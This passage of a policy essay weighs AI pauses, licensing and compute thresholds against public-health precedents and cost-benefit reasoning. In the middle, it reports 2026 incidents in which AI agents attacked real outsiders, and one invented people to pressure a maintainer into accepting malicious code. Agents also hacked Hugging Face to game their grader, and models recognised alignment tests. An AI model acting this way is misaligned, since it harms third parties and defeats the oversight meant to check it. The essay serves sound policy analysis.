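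The precautionary principle doesn't settle the matter either. Selgelid reports Cass Sunstein's objection that a strict version would forbid both developing genetically modified crops, which might be dangerous, and not developing them, since they might prevent a famine. Sunstein prefers a principle that applies only to catastrophes above some threshold of likelihood. Selgelid points out that even this version can forbid both acting and not acting if each carries a risk above the threshold. This problem arises for anyone who thinks that uncontrolled AI could end humanity and that enforcing a pause could lead to a lasting tyranny.

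If a restriction could itself cause a disaster comparable to the one it is meant to prevent, officials can compare the two risks and ask which choice lowers the total. A ban on every computer might well fail this test, because it would probably cause famine and war. Requiring a minimum likelihood of catastrophe would also stop people from using a one-in-a-million chance to justify any restriction they like. Both methods require estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

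The prospect of extinction can stop the proportionality test from limiting how much a government may demand, at least when officials multiply tiny probabilities by unlimited losses. The other tests still apply. Necessity requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that would work, such as a licence rather than a pause if both would reduce the risk equally. Birch's first test rules out torture whatever the stakes.

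### Justifications that change at the border

Johnson and colleagues argue that justifications for coercion don't travel well even within public health. They examine three policies.

In Malawi, a court may order an HIV test for someone accused of knowingly infecting others. The harm principle seems to support this, but Johnson and colleagues ask how far testing reduces transmission, and how far that effect depends on access to treatment and prevention. An order that protects people in one country could do very little in another. They also discuss programmes in which people take test kits home to their partners. Where violence against women is common, a woman who brings home a kit may seem to be accusing her partner of infidelity, which could put her in danger.

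The South African state did not require COVID-19 vaccination, but some employers did. Goldrush Group, a gaming company, dismissed an employee who refused, and a labour arbitration body ruled the dismissal fair because she was in daily contact with co-workers. Johnson and colleagues think the ruling fits the duty of easy rescue, on the view that an injection is a small sacrifice. They doubt that losing a job is a small sacrifice where other work is hard to find and many people have few savings.

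Their European case is the EU's ban on giving preventive antibiotics to healthy herds. A farmer may still give them to an individual healthy animal at high risk of infection. British farmers had already voluntarily cut their use of these drugs by 55 per cent since 2014, so Johnson and colleagues doubt that Britain needs the same ban.

These cases weaken the AI comparison less than they might seem to, because the same tests should give different answers in different places. The British ban looks unnecessary because a milder measure was working, which the necessity test is meant to detect. In Malawi and South Africa, facts about treatment and jobs affect whether a policy is effective or proportionate.

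Johnson and colleagues also make a claim that is harder to answer, that the presumption that individual liberty comes first and coercion needs a special excuse is a product of Western bioethics. In communities that define a person through relationships with others, the initial objection to a coercive test may be weaker. Under Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition centred on community, officials might first consider reciprocity, the common good and peaceful relations.

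The claim probably matters more for frontier AI than for farm antibiotics, since a few companies in a few countries could endanger everyone. A worldwide pause, or a decision to keep building, might not satisfy public justification in Malawi if its supporters defended it only by weighing a company's freedom against public safety.

### Medicines and altered viruses

Some parts of public health, such as drug approval, resemble AI regulation more closely than quarantine does. A company generally has to run trials and convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The restriction applies to a product, and the company that made it and will profit from it has the burden of proof.

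*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring similar approval for frontier AI, and it cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper "An FDA for AI". The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But *Certified Safe* doesn't propose extending approval to frontier models immediately, because regulators would first have to do a good deal of preparatory work.

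The comparison with medicines has limits. Drug trials begin with a small number of volunteers, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. But during an internal test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part. A licence required only before release would have come too late to prevent this, so an AI licence might have to cover training and testing as well. An AI model, unlike a drug, can also try to outwit its tests. Finally, regulators approve a medicine for particular uses, while people can use a general AI model in ways its developer never thought of.

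Gain-of-function research is a closer match. In late 2011, a U.S. advisory board reviewed two studies in which scientists had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to halt this work for 60 days, then extended the halt to about a year.

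In 2014, U.S. government laboratories reported a series of safety failures, including shipments of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. These had nothing to do with gain-of-function research, but they prompted the government to pause funding for some of it on 17 October. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, sets out the terms:

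- The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.
- It applied to every federal agency.
- The head of an agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."
- It would last until a broad public deliberation had produced a new policy.

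As with frontier AI, the restrictions applied to the people creating the hazard, and the government acted before the disaster it feared had happened. Expert estimates of the risk also differed enormously. Selgelid cites critics who put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that work with his precautions would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

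The deliberation included two symposia, a commissioned study of risks and benefits, and a report from the advisory board. In December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process and lifted the pause for its own funding. Under the new rules, the department could fund the creation of a dangerous pathogen only if that pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein considers this condition the most important because it excluded diseases that would probably never threaten anyone unless a laboratory made them.

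The rules also included a version of the necessity test, which a study passed only if no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Evans (2018) objected in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that a different experiment might promote the same values. For instance, a safer vaccine study might protect as many people without answering the risky study's question. An AI developer could exploit the same loophole by asking a question that only a larger model could answer.

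The department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work.

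Selgelid wrote his analysis for the deliberation, at the request of the National Institutes of Health. He decided against a list of conditions that every study must meet, and proposed eight considerations on which a study can do better or worse:

- the importance of the research question
- proportionality
- minimising risk
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- justice
- democratic decision-making
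- the quality of the evidence
- engagement with other countries

As in his later paper with Allen, strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. He doubted that anyone could say exactly how good a result must be to count as adequate, and he wanted the public's attitude to risk to decide the hard cases. A company planning a training run would find it hard to predict the verdict.

The U.S. government has since preferred firmer rules. After the second funding pause, in 2025, its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for experiments with any of seven dangerous outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that a ban would hamper the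 response to future outbreaks. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so suspending them appears to fail the test of least infringement.

The ban in the 2026 policy mostly does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents. It applies if researchers propose to make the agent, or if the work involves certain foreign institutions or people.

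The table shows which features of frontier AI these public health cases share. "Partly" means a case has the feature in a weaker form.

| Feature of frontier AI | Quarantine | Farm antibiotics ban | Medicines licensing | Gain-of-function pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule restricts an activity or product, not a person's movements | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Those under restriction help create the danger and benefit from it | no | yes | yes | yes |
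| The danger has no natural end | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rivals abroad can continue the work | no | partly | partly | yes |
| The danger can plan against the measure | no | no | no | no |
| The worst case is human extinction | no | no | no | partly |

The gain-of-function pause is the best match, but it supports an AI pause less than the table suggests, because the government was only withholding its own money. Epstein stresses that neither this pause nor the policies that followed could reach privately funded research. Selgelid thinks declining to fund a study needs less justification than censoring it, because declining doesn't directly interfere with anyone's freedom. Frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs, so a government could pause those runs only by forbidding them, which would need a stronger justification.

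### Harm reduction before coercion

Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, borrow a different idea from public health, harm reduction, which means preferring a practical measure that does some good to an ideal one that faces serious obstacles. Needle exchanges, for example, accept that some people will inject drugs and try to keep those people from catching HIV.

Wagner and colleagues regard traditional legislation as the ideal for AI, but they would begin with "soft law", meaning standards and rules that are often voluntary and quick to revise. They argue that lawmakers move slowly and that a legal definition of AI may be out of date soon after it takes effect, so that it blocks useful systems and misses harmful ones.

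They recognise that soft law is hard to enforce, and they propose tying it to binding law later. For example, a regulator could treat a company that met the standards as complying with the regulations. American regulators already use the standards of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, in this way. Wagner and colleagues had also proposed writing ethical standards into the terms for using an AI system and giving a partly governmental body the power to enforce them.

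Starting with voluntary standards suits the harms that Wagner and colleagues mainly discuss, such as biased lending, deepfakes and damage to teenagers' mental health. These harms are serious, but they recur, so regulators can learn from one failure and revise the standard before the next. Wagner and colleagues mention "apocalyptic scenarios" only to set them aside. Their approach is much riskier if the first failure could be permanent.

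Soft law on AI is plentiful. Wagner and colleagues cite a review that identified 78 themes across 638 AI frameworks, none of which focused on public health. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, some of them binding, and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. A developer could follow many standards and still have no way to shut down a dangerous model.

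## How much evidence of danger is enough to restrict

When governments closed borders and schools in early 2020, nobody knew how bad COVID-19 would get. The British government's scientific advisers avoided words like "forecast". As Birch recounts, they modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and gave it no probability, because they didn't think the data could support one. But they could already count deaths of the kind they feared. By 11 March, when the World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic, it knew of more than 118,000 cases and 4,291 deaths. Modellers at Imperial College London assumed, based on how fast the epidemic had grown in Wuhan, that each infected person would infect about 2.4 others if nobody took precautions.

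As of late 2026, there are documented incidents of AI models attacking real targets, and test results on how often they do so, but no series of deaths from which a modeller could extrapolate to extinction. Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. Belrose, in comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent that year, Häggström's estimate is in double digits, and some of the experts in Soares's comparison with a bridge give figures above 90 per cent. A government can't check any of these figures the way it can check a death count.

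### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models with the developers' safeguards switched off to measure the most they can do. In July 2026 it asked seven models to break into a simulated computer network and gave them access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

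The conditions made such behaviour more likely. A faulty prompt in some runs implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. However, AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would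 be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models behave this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Three successive OpenAI models did so in 0, 7 and 32 per cent. An earlier Anthropic model did so in 8 per cent, and three later ones in 1 per cent or less.

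These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every scenario began with a record of failed attempts at a hard hacking task. The rate fell in the later Anthropic models, but those models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether they behave better or are just better at spotting a test. The OpenAI model with the 32 per cent rate stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had believed they were real.

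The replay result probably matters more to a regulator than the 60 per cent figure, because it means that a model's correct answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. AISI (2026) notes that people increasingly let models carry out such tasks unsupervised. But the test provides no direct evidence about extinction, since the agent was trying to solve an exercise and a careful volunteer was enough to stop it.

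The attack on Hugging Face the same month involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of it to tasks that were too hard. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for answers on other people's computers. Some had read the published description of the test, wrongly concluded that the grader would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and kept attacking for days after they had the answer.

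METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated without payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agreed scope covered only 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's safeguards.

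A sceptic could fairly call all this elaborate cheating on a test. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and controls of its public product.

That is only partly reassuring, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the most capable systems will usually run inside a company before anyone else can use them. A loss of control also doesn't require an AI that is hostile to people. An agent that treats a stranger's servers as a way to get a better score is already doing, on a small scale, what people who worry about extinction describe, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

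The two incidents show that developers can lose control of current agents, but not that a future system could keep running after people tried to stop it or do enough damage to threaten everyone. Extinction would require both, and so far the case for each rests mostly on argument.

### Birch's maxim

Birch designed his maxim for threats of this sort, where officials have some evidence but no usable probability. Under the maxim, a state should take proportionate precautions against any urgent and credible threat of grave harm. A harm is grave if a state would fail in its duty to its citizens by making no attempt to guard against it. A threat is urgent if the state must act now rather than wait to see how it develops. A threat can be credible without being certain or even highly probable, but Birch still requires substantial evidence. Officials then use the PARC tests to decide which precautions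 are proportionate.

Birch gives no numerical threshold for any of his four terms. He thinks they are imprecise but not arbitrary, like "bald", which has no exact cutoff in number of hairs. He would ask 150 to 300 randomly chosen citizens to question the scientists and vote on whether a threat qualifies. Scientists can judge how good the evidence is, but he doesn't want experts alone to decide how good it has to be, because that depends partly on what people stand to lose.

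The usual alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Birch doubts that it suits pandemics, partly because the probabilities are too vague. If officials press scientists for numbers anyway, they get personal hunches shaped by the scientists' own values and biases. People also reasonably differ in how much risk they will accept, but a standard analysis treats it as irrational to decide by anything other than this total. He also doubts that anyone can measure a child's lost schooling and an older person's death in the same unit.

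All of this applies to AI, and the objection about probabilities is stronger for AI than it was for COVID-19. Each week of the pandemic brought more cases from which to estimate how fast the virus spread and how often it killed. There is no comparable stream of data to correct estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, so much of the difference between estimates of 1 per cent and 90 per cent probably comes from people's starting assumptions. Averaging the estimates would hide those assumptions without making them better supported.

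Birch also thinks the bar for credibility should fall as the stakes rise. When a risk threatens the whole of humanity, he would take it seriously "even if the evidence is quite thin", and he notes that writers on AI safety often make this point. The idea is sensible within limits. People put up with smoke alarms that go off when someone burns the toast, because a missed fire is so much worse than a false alarm. But the idea is hard to reconcile with his demand for substantial evidence. Perhaps he means evidence that would be thin by the standards of ordinary regulation but still concerns a specific threat. He doesn't say how thin the evidence can be, which is the main thing a government would need to know when deciding how to respond to a risk of extinction.

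Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, considered the same question in early 2025. It accepted that AI threatens serious damage, but doubted that anyone knew enough about the danger to trigger the precautionary principle, because experts disagreed sharply. It also endorsed much of Cass Sunstein's criticism that the principle is "hopelessly vague" and may appeal to people because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains. The incidents of July 2026 weaken that doubt about loss of control, but have done little to settle the disagreement about extinction.

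### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the evidence runs out before anyone has won the argument. The burden of proof determines what happens then.

The Wingspread Statement, a version of the precautionary principle that environmental advocates issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. Birch's maxim doesn't specify who bears that burden. Belrose places it on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. Belrose would accept a moratorium only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweighed its drawbacks.

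The rarity of pauses proves little about a technology whose own makers warn of extinction. Belrose's presumption still has some value as protection against miscalculation, because the benefits of an invention are hard to foresee. A society that banned everything someone calculated to be slightly harmful on balance would have gone without many useful things.

Putting the whole burden of proof on developers creates a different problem, because it's unclear what evidence would meet it. Passing a test proves little if the model can recognise the test, a difficulty that researchers at AISI ran into with the later Anthropic models. A rule against training any model until somebody has proved it safe might therefore amount to a permanent ban.

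It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof, as licensing can, so that the state has to justify the rule and the developer has to make the case for its own model. A pause doesn't divide the burden, because it would stop even a developer that could make a good case for its model. The July incidents are strong evidence that agents that are good at hacking can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that any given measure would help.

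### The break-even probability

Despite Birch's objections, a simple cost-benefit calculation is useful for showing what a person has to believe in order to support a restriction. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk. If the government does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it adopts the measure, the expected loss is (1 − *e*)*pL*, and it also pays *C*. The measure is worthwhile when

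*pL* > (1 − *e*)*pL* + *C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C* / (*eL*).

If a measure costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, the break-even probability of the disaster is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5 per cent. If the measure would also cause an expected 0.5 units of harm, perhaps by delaying useful medicines, its total cost rises to 1.5 units and the break-even probability to 0.75 per cent.

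The effectiveness of the measure matters as much as the danger. If the measure removed only a fiftieth of the risk instead of a fifth, the threshold would rise from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent. The formula can also include a burden of proof. Requiring benefits to be three times the costs, which is one way to read Belrose's "significantly", would raise the threshold from 0.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

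None of these adjustments makes much difference once the loss is large enough. In the table, the cost stays at 1 and the measure always removes a fifth of the risk. The last column replaces the fixed harm of 0.5 with a 0.05 per cent chance that the measure causes a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. When *L* is 1,000, the expected harm is the same in both cases, because 0.05 per cent of 1,000 is 0.5.

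| Loss *L* | Break-even *p*, no new harm | With a fixed new harm of 0.5 | With a 0.05% chance of an equal disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.30% |
| 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.00075% | 0.25% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000005% | 0.00000075% | 0.25% |

In the second and third columns, the break-even probability falls towards zero as the loss grows, which is why extinction can make almost any restriction look proportionate. In the last column, it stops falling at 0.25 per cent. If the measure has a chance *q* of causing an equally large disaster, the break-even probability becomes *C* / (*eL*) + *q*/*e*, and *q*/*e* stays the same however large the loss is.

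This helps to explain why people who all take extinction seriously can disagree completely about a pause. Belrose guessed that a successful global pause would bring a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny, and regards permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Then even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would be worthwhile only if that risk was above 30 per cent, and Belrose puts it at 1 or 2 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is instead 1 per cent and the pause removes a fifth of the risk, the threshold is 5 per cent, and Alexander's estimate of 20 per cent is well above it. But if Alexander accepted Belrose's figure for tyranny, he would have to reject the pause too. They therefore disagree at least as much about what a pause would do as about how dangerous AI is.

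### Whether a floor of credibility helps

Requiring a minimum of evidence does prevent the silliest results. Suppose someone claims that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-100-million chance of ending the world. With a loss of a billion units, that chance is above the break-even probability in the second column, so restricting the program would be justified under the formula but not under Birch's maxim, which requires a credible threat.

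If the minimum evidence required falls as the stakes rise, however, it may fall as fast as the threshold in the formula and block nothing, so it has to stop falling somewhere. Sunstein's minimum likelihood is one stopping point, but it requires probabilities that officials lack. A more practical minimum would require a known way the harm could come about and some observation of its early stages. Loss of control over AI agents meets that standard after July 2026, and the spreadsheet does not. Extinction meets it only as a possible continuation of something people have observed on a small scale. That seems enough to justify precautions that impose light burdens, but it is thin support for very burdensome ones, at least for anyone who agrees with Kass that heavier burdens need better evidence.

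The same standard of evidence should apply to the dangers of restriction, since the claim that an agreement on AI chips could lead to a permanent world tyranny is also a forecast.

A minimum threshold also can't determine how far a restriction should go. Once a threat meets the threshold, the enormous potential loss goes back into the formula, which then justifies a burdensome pause about as readily as a duty to file reports.

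### The price of waiting

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The break-in followed about two weeks later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't find out for another week.

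The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they could have at the time, and stopping work for every alert would be expensive. OpenAI has nevertheless, in effect, shifted the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A company that waits too long may still be able to switch off its own machines, but a government might lose the means to restrain AI at all. *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this risk. It describes a possible future agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and limits research into more efficient training. It lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable. Four are reversible, such as a lack of political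 will to enforce the rules. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, and the other five are almost impossible to reverse.

One of those five is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it once it is trained. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

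Better algorithms also make limits on computing power less effective over time. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today, one chip could do the same job after a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster rate. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue that far, but limits on large data centres would stop working long before one chip was enough.

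*The Closing Window* acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so the paper recommends acting early. But an unknown deadline could justify acting at any time, on any evidence. Whether it is worth waiting depends on how burdensome the measure is.

The measure in the break-even example has a cost of 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000. Suppose a government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent, and that a year of research would show which. If it acts now, it avoids an expected loss of 2 at a cost of 1, for an average gain of 1. If it waits and acts only if the danger proves real, it gains 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. So waiting is better if the government can still act in a year. If there is a chance *w* that it can't, the average gain from waiting falls to 1.5 × (1 − *w*), and acting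 now is better once *w* is above a third.

If the measure costs only 0.1, acting now gains 1.9 units and waiting gains at most 1.95, so even a 3 per cent chance of losing the option to act later makes acting now better. The example leaves out the possibility of a disaster during the year of waiting, which would favour acting now in both cases.

Most of what *The Closing Window* recommends is meant to impose only light burdens. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, make companies report their models' capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. The paper also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would be a serious burden, because it would make small buyers dependent on a few big companies.

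A pause is much more like the expensive measure. One argument for a pause is that a dangerous model can't be reliably deleted, so a limit on training would have to come before the model that proves it necessary. But to justify a pause now on the grounds that the window for imposing one is closing, its supporters would have to show that governments are quite likely to lose the ability to do so within the next year or two. *The Closing Window* gives good reasons to think that ability is shrinking, but it doesn't estimate how fast.

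## Whether a less restrictive measure would work

Even strong evidence of danger doesn't justify a pause if a milder measure would achieve the same goal. Both people who fear extinction and people who dislike regulation often compare a pause only with doing nothing, which leaves out the measures in between.

The table ranks six measures from least to most restrictive. The ranking applies the Nuffield Council's intervention ladder to AI and is not the Council's own.

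| Measure | What it could prevent | Main cost | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Risks that a company takes only because nobody is watching | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | A company that discloses a danger and carries on |
| Outside testing | Releases whose dangers the developer missed or played down | Delay, and outsiders' access to sensitive systems | A model that recognises tests, or a danger nobody tests for |
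| Licensing | Release of a model that fails the tests | Later access to useful models, and an advantage for firms that can afford to comply | Harm before release, or a regulator that can't judge the evidence |
| Compute controls | Large training runs in secret, or by people who would ignore other rules | Monitoring of data centres and dearer chips | Better algorithms and untracked chips |
| Conditional pause | Further development after an agreed warning sign | Little until the sign appears, then the full cost of a pause | A sign that comes too late, or that people dispute |
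| General pause | Frontier development in every country that joins | Delay to all the benefits of new models | Countries that stay out, and secret projects |

The order is rough and mostly reflects how much work each measure stops. Compute controls are the hardest to place because they range from a duty to report chip purchases, which is less restrictive than any licence, to a worldwide cap on training, which is more restrictive than many pauses. A conditional pause restricts hardly anyone if it never takes effect.

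### Disclosure, testing and licensing

Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, decided that this was no longer enough. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them. In his experience with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, requirements that hardly matter can take 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Disclosure was supposed to produce evidence for better rules, and he thinks that evidence has arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity.

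He now wants governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He would leave harsher measures until AI is more like nuclear material than an airliner.

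Amodei argues that the danger has grown beyond what disclosure laws can handle. Upshur's principle would require that these laws had been tried and had failed, which Amodei doesn't claim. His argument does meet the necessity condition of Childress and colleagues, which requires only a good reason to expect the milder measure to fall short. The reason here is that publishing an alarming test result doesn't keep a model off the market.

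Two bills in the U.S. Congress would be partial steps towards licensing. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing such a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Requiring developers to take a test is less restrictive than licensing, which requires them to pass it.

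The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has the same threshold. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
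| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report a serious incident within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation, which reports at least every six months |

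Under the bill, the government would license assessors rather than models. A very large developer would have to answer an assessor's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill sets no penalty for declining to follow them. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. For anything less urgent, the bill relies on publicity, so it belongs on the testing rung.

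The bill has two weaknesses. A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests, so a company that spent $10 billion on building superintelligence and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits and assessments. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a report on a model until it released that model.

The other weakness is the standard that assessors apply. They judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. This standard tests proportionality but not necessity. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass while carrying a risk that a cheap precaution would have removed. Childress and colleagues wanted to rule out this purely utilitarian result.

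Neither bill would have been certain to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so an assessor might have objected to a test that kept running after an alert. But its 72-hour period begins when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI took about a week to find out about the attack.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors. Neither bill had become law by the end of that month.

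### Why a compute threshold catches too much or too little

Both bills use computing power to decide which models count as dangerous, because a government can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Only a few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier training needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to find existing chips, including sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

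The proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to complete one of 10²². The rule would therefore stop large secret projects but not small ones.

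The harder problem is where to set the limit:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement, lower limit | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft international agreement, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Reporting, with audits and assessments for larger developers |

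The EU figure comes from *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024). Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The draft agreement would ban training another model on that scale, while the other rules in the table would not apply to a model that small.

A threshold can cover models that pose no systemic risk. The EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the law, read literally, would label any such model a systemic risk even if near-perfect safeguards made it harmless. The paper argues that regulators should also have to show that the model poses a systemic risk. That would be fairer to developers, but it would give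 up the main advantage of a threshold, which is avoiding arguments over which models are covered.

A threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing power. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ after about two years at the slowest rate of improvement that *The Closing Window* cites, or after about seven months at the fastest. It would then be well below the American threshold but just as dangerous.

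The FRONTIER Act would make this worse. Officials would review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but they could only raise it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary, harmless models come to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but officials would need a new law to cover dangerous models that fall below that figure.

False alarms matter less when a threshold triggers outside testing than when it triggers a ban. If it triggers testing, a false alarm means one developer undergoes an unnecessary test, so officials can set the threshold low. Under a ban, every false alarm prevents a useful product from being built. A threshold is therefore a good way to select models for testing but a poor basis for a ban, unless officials accept that the ban will stop many harmless projects.

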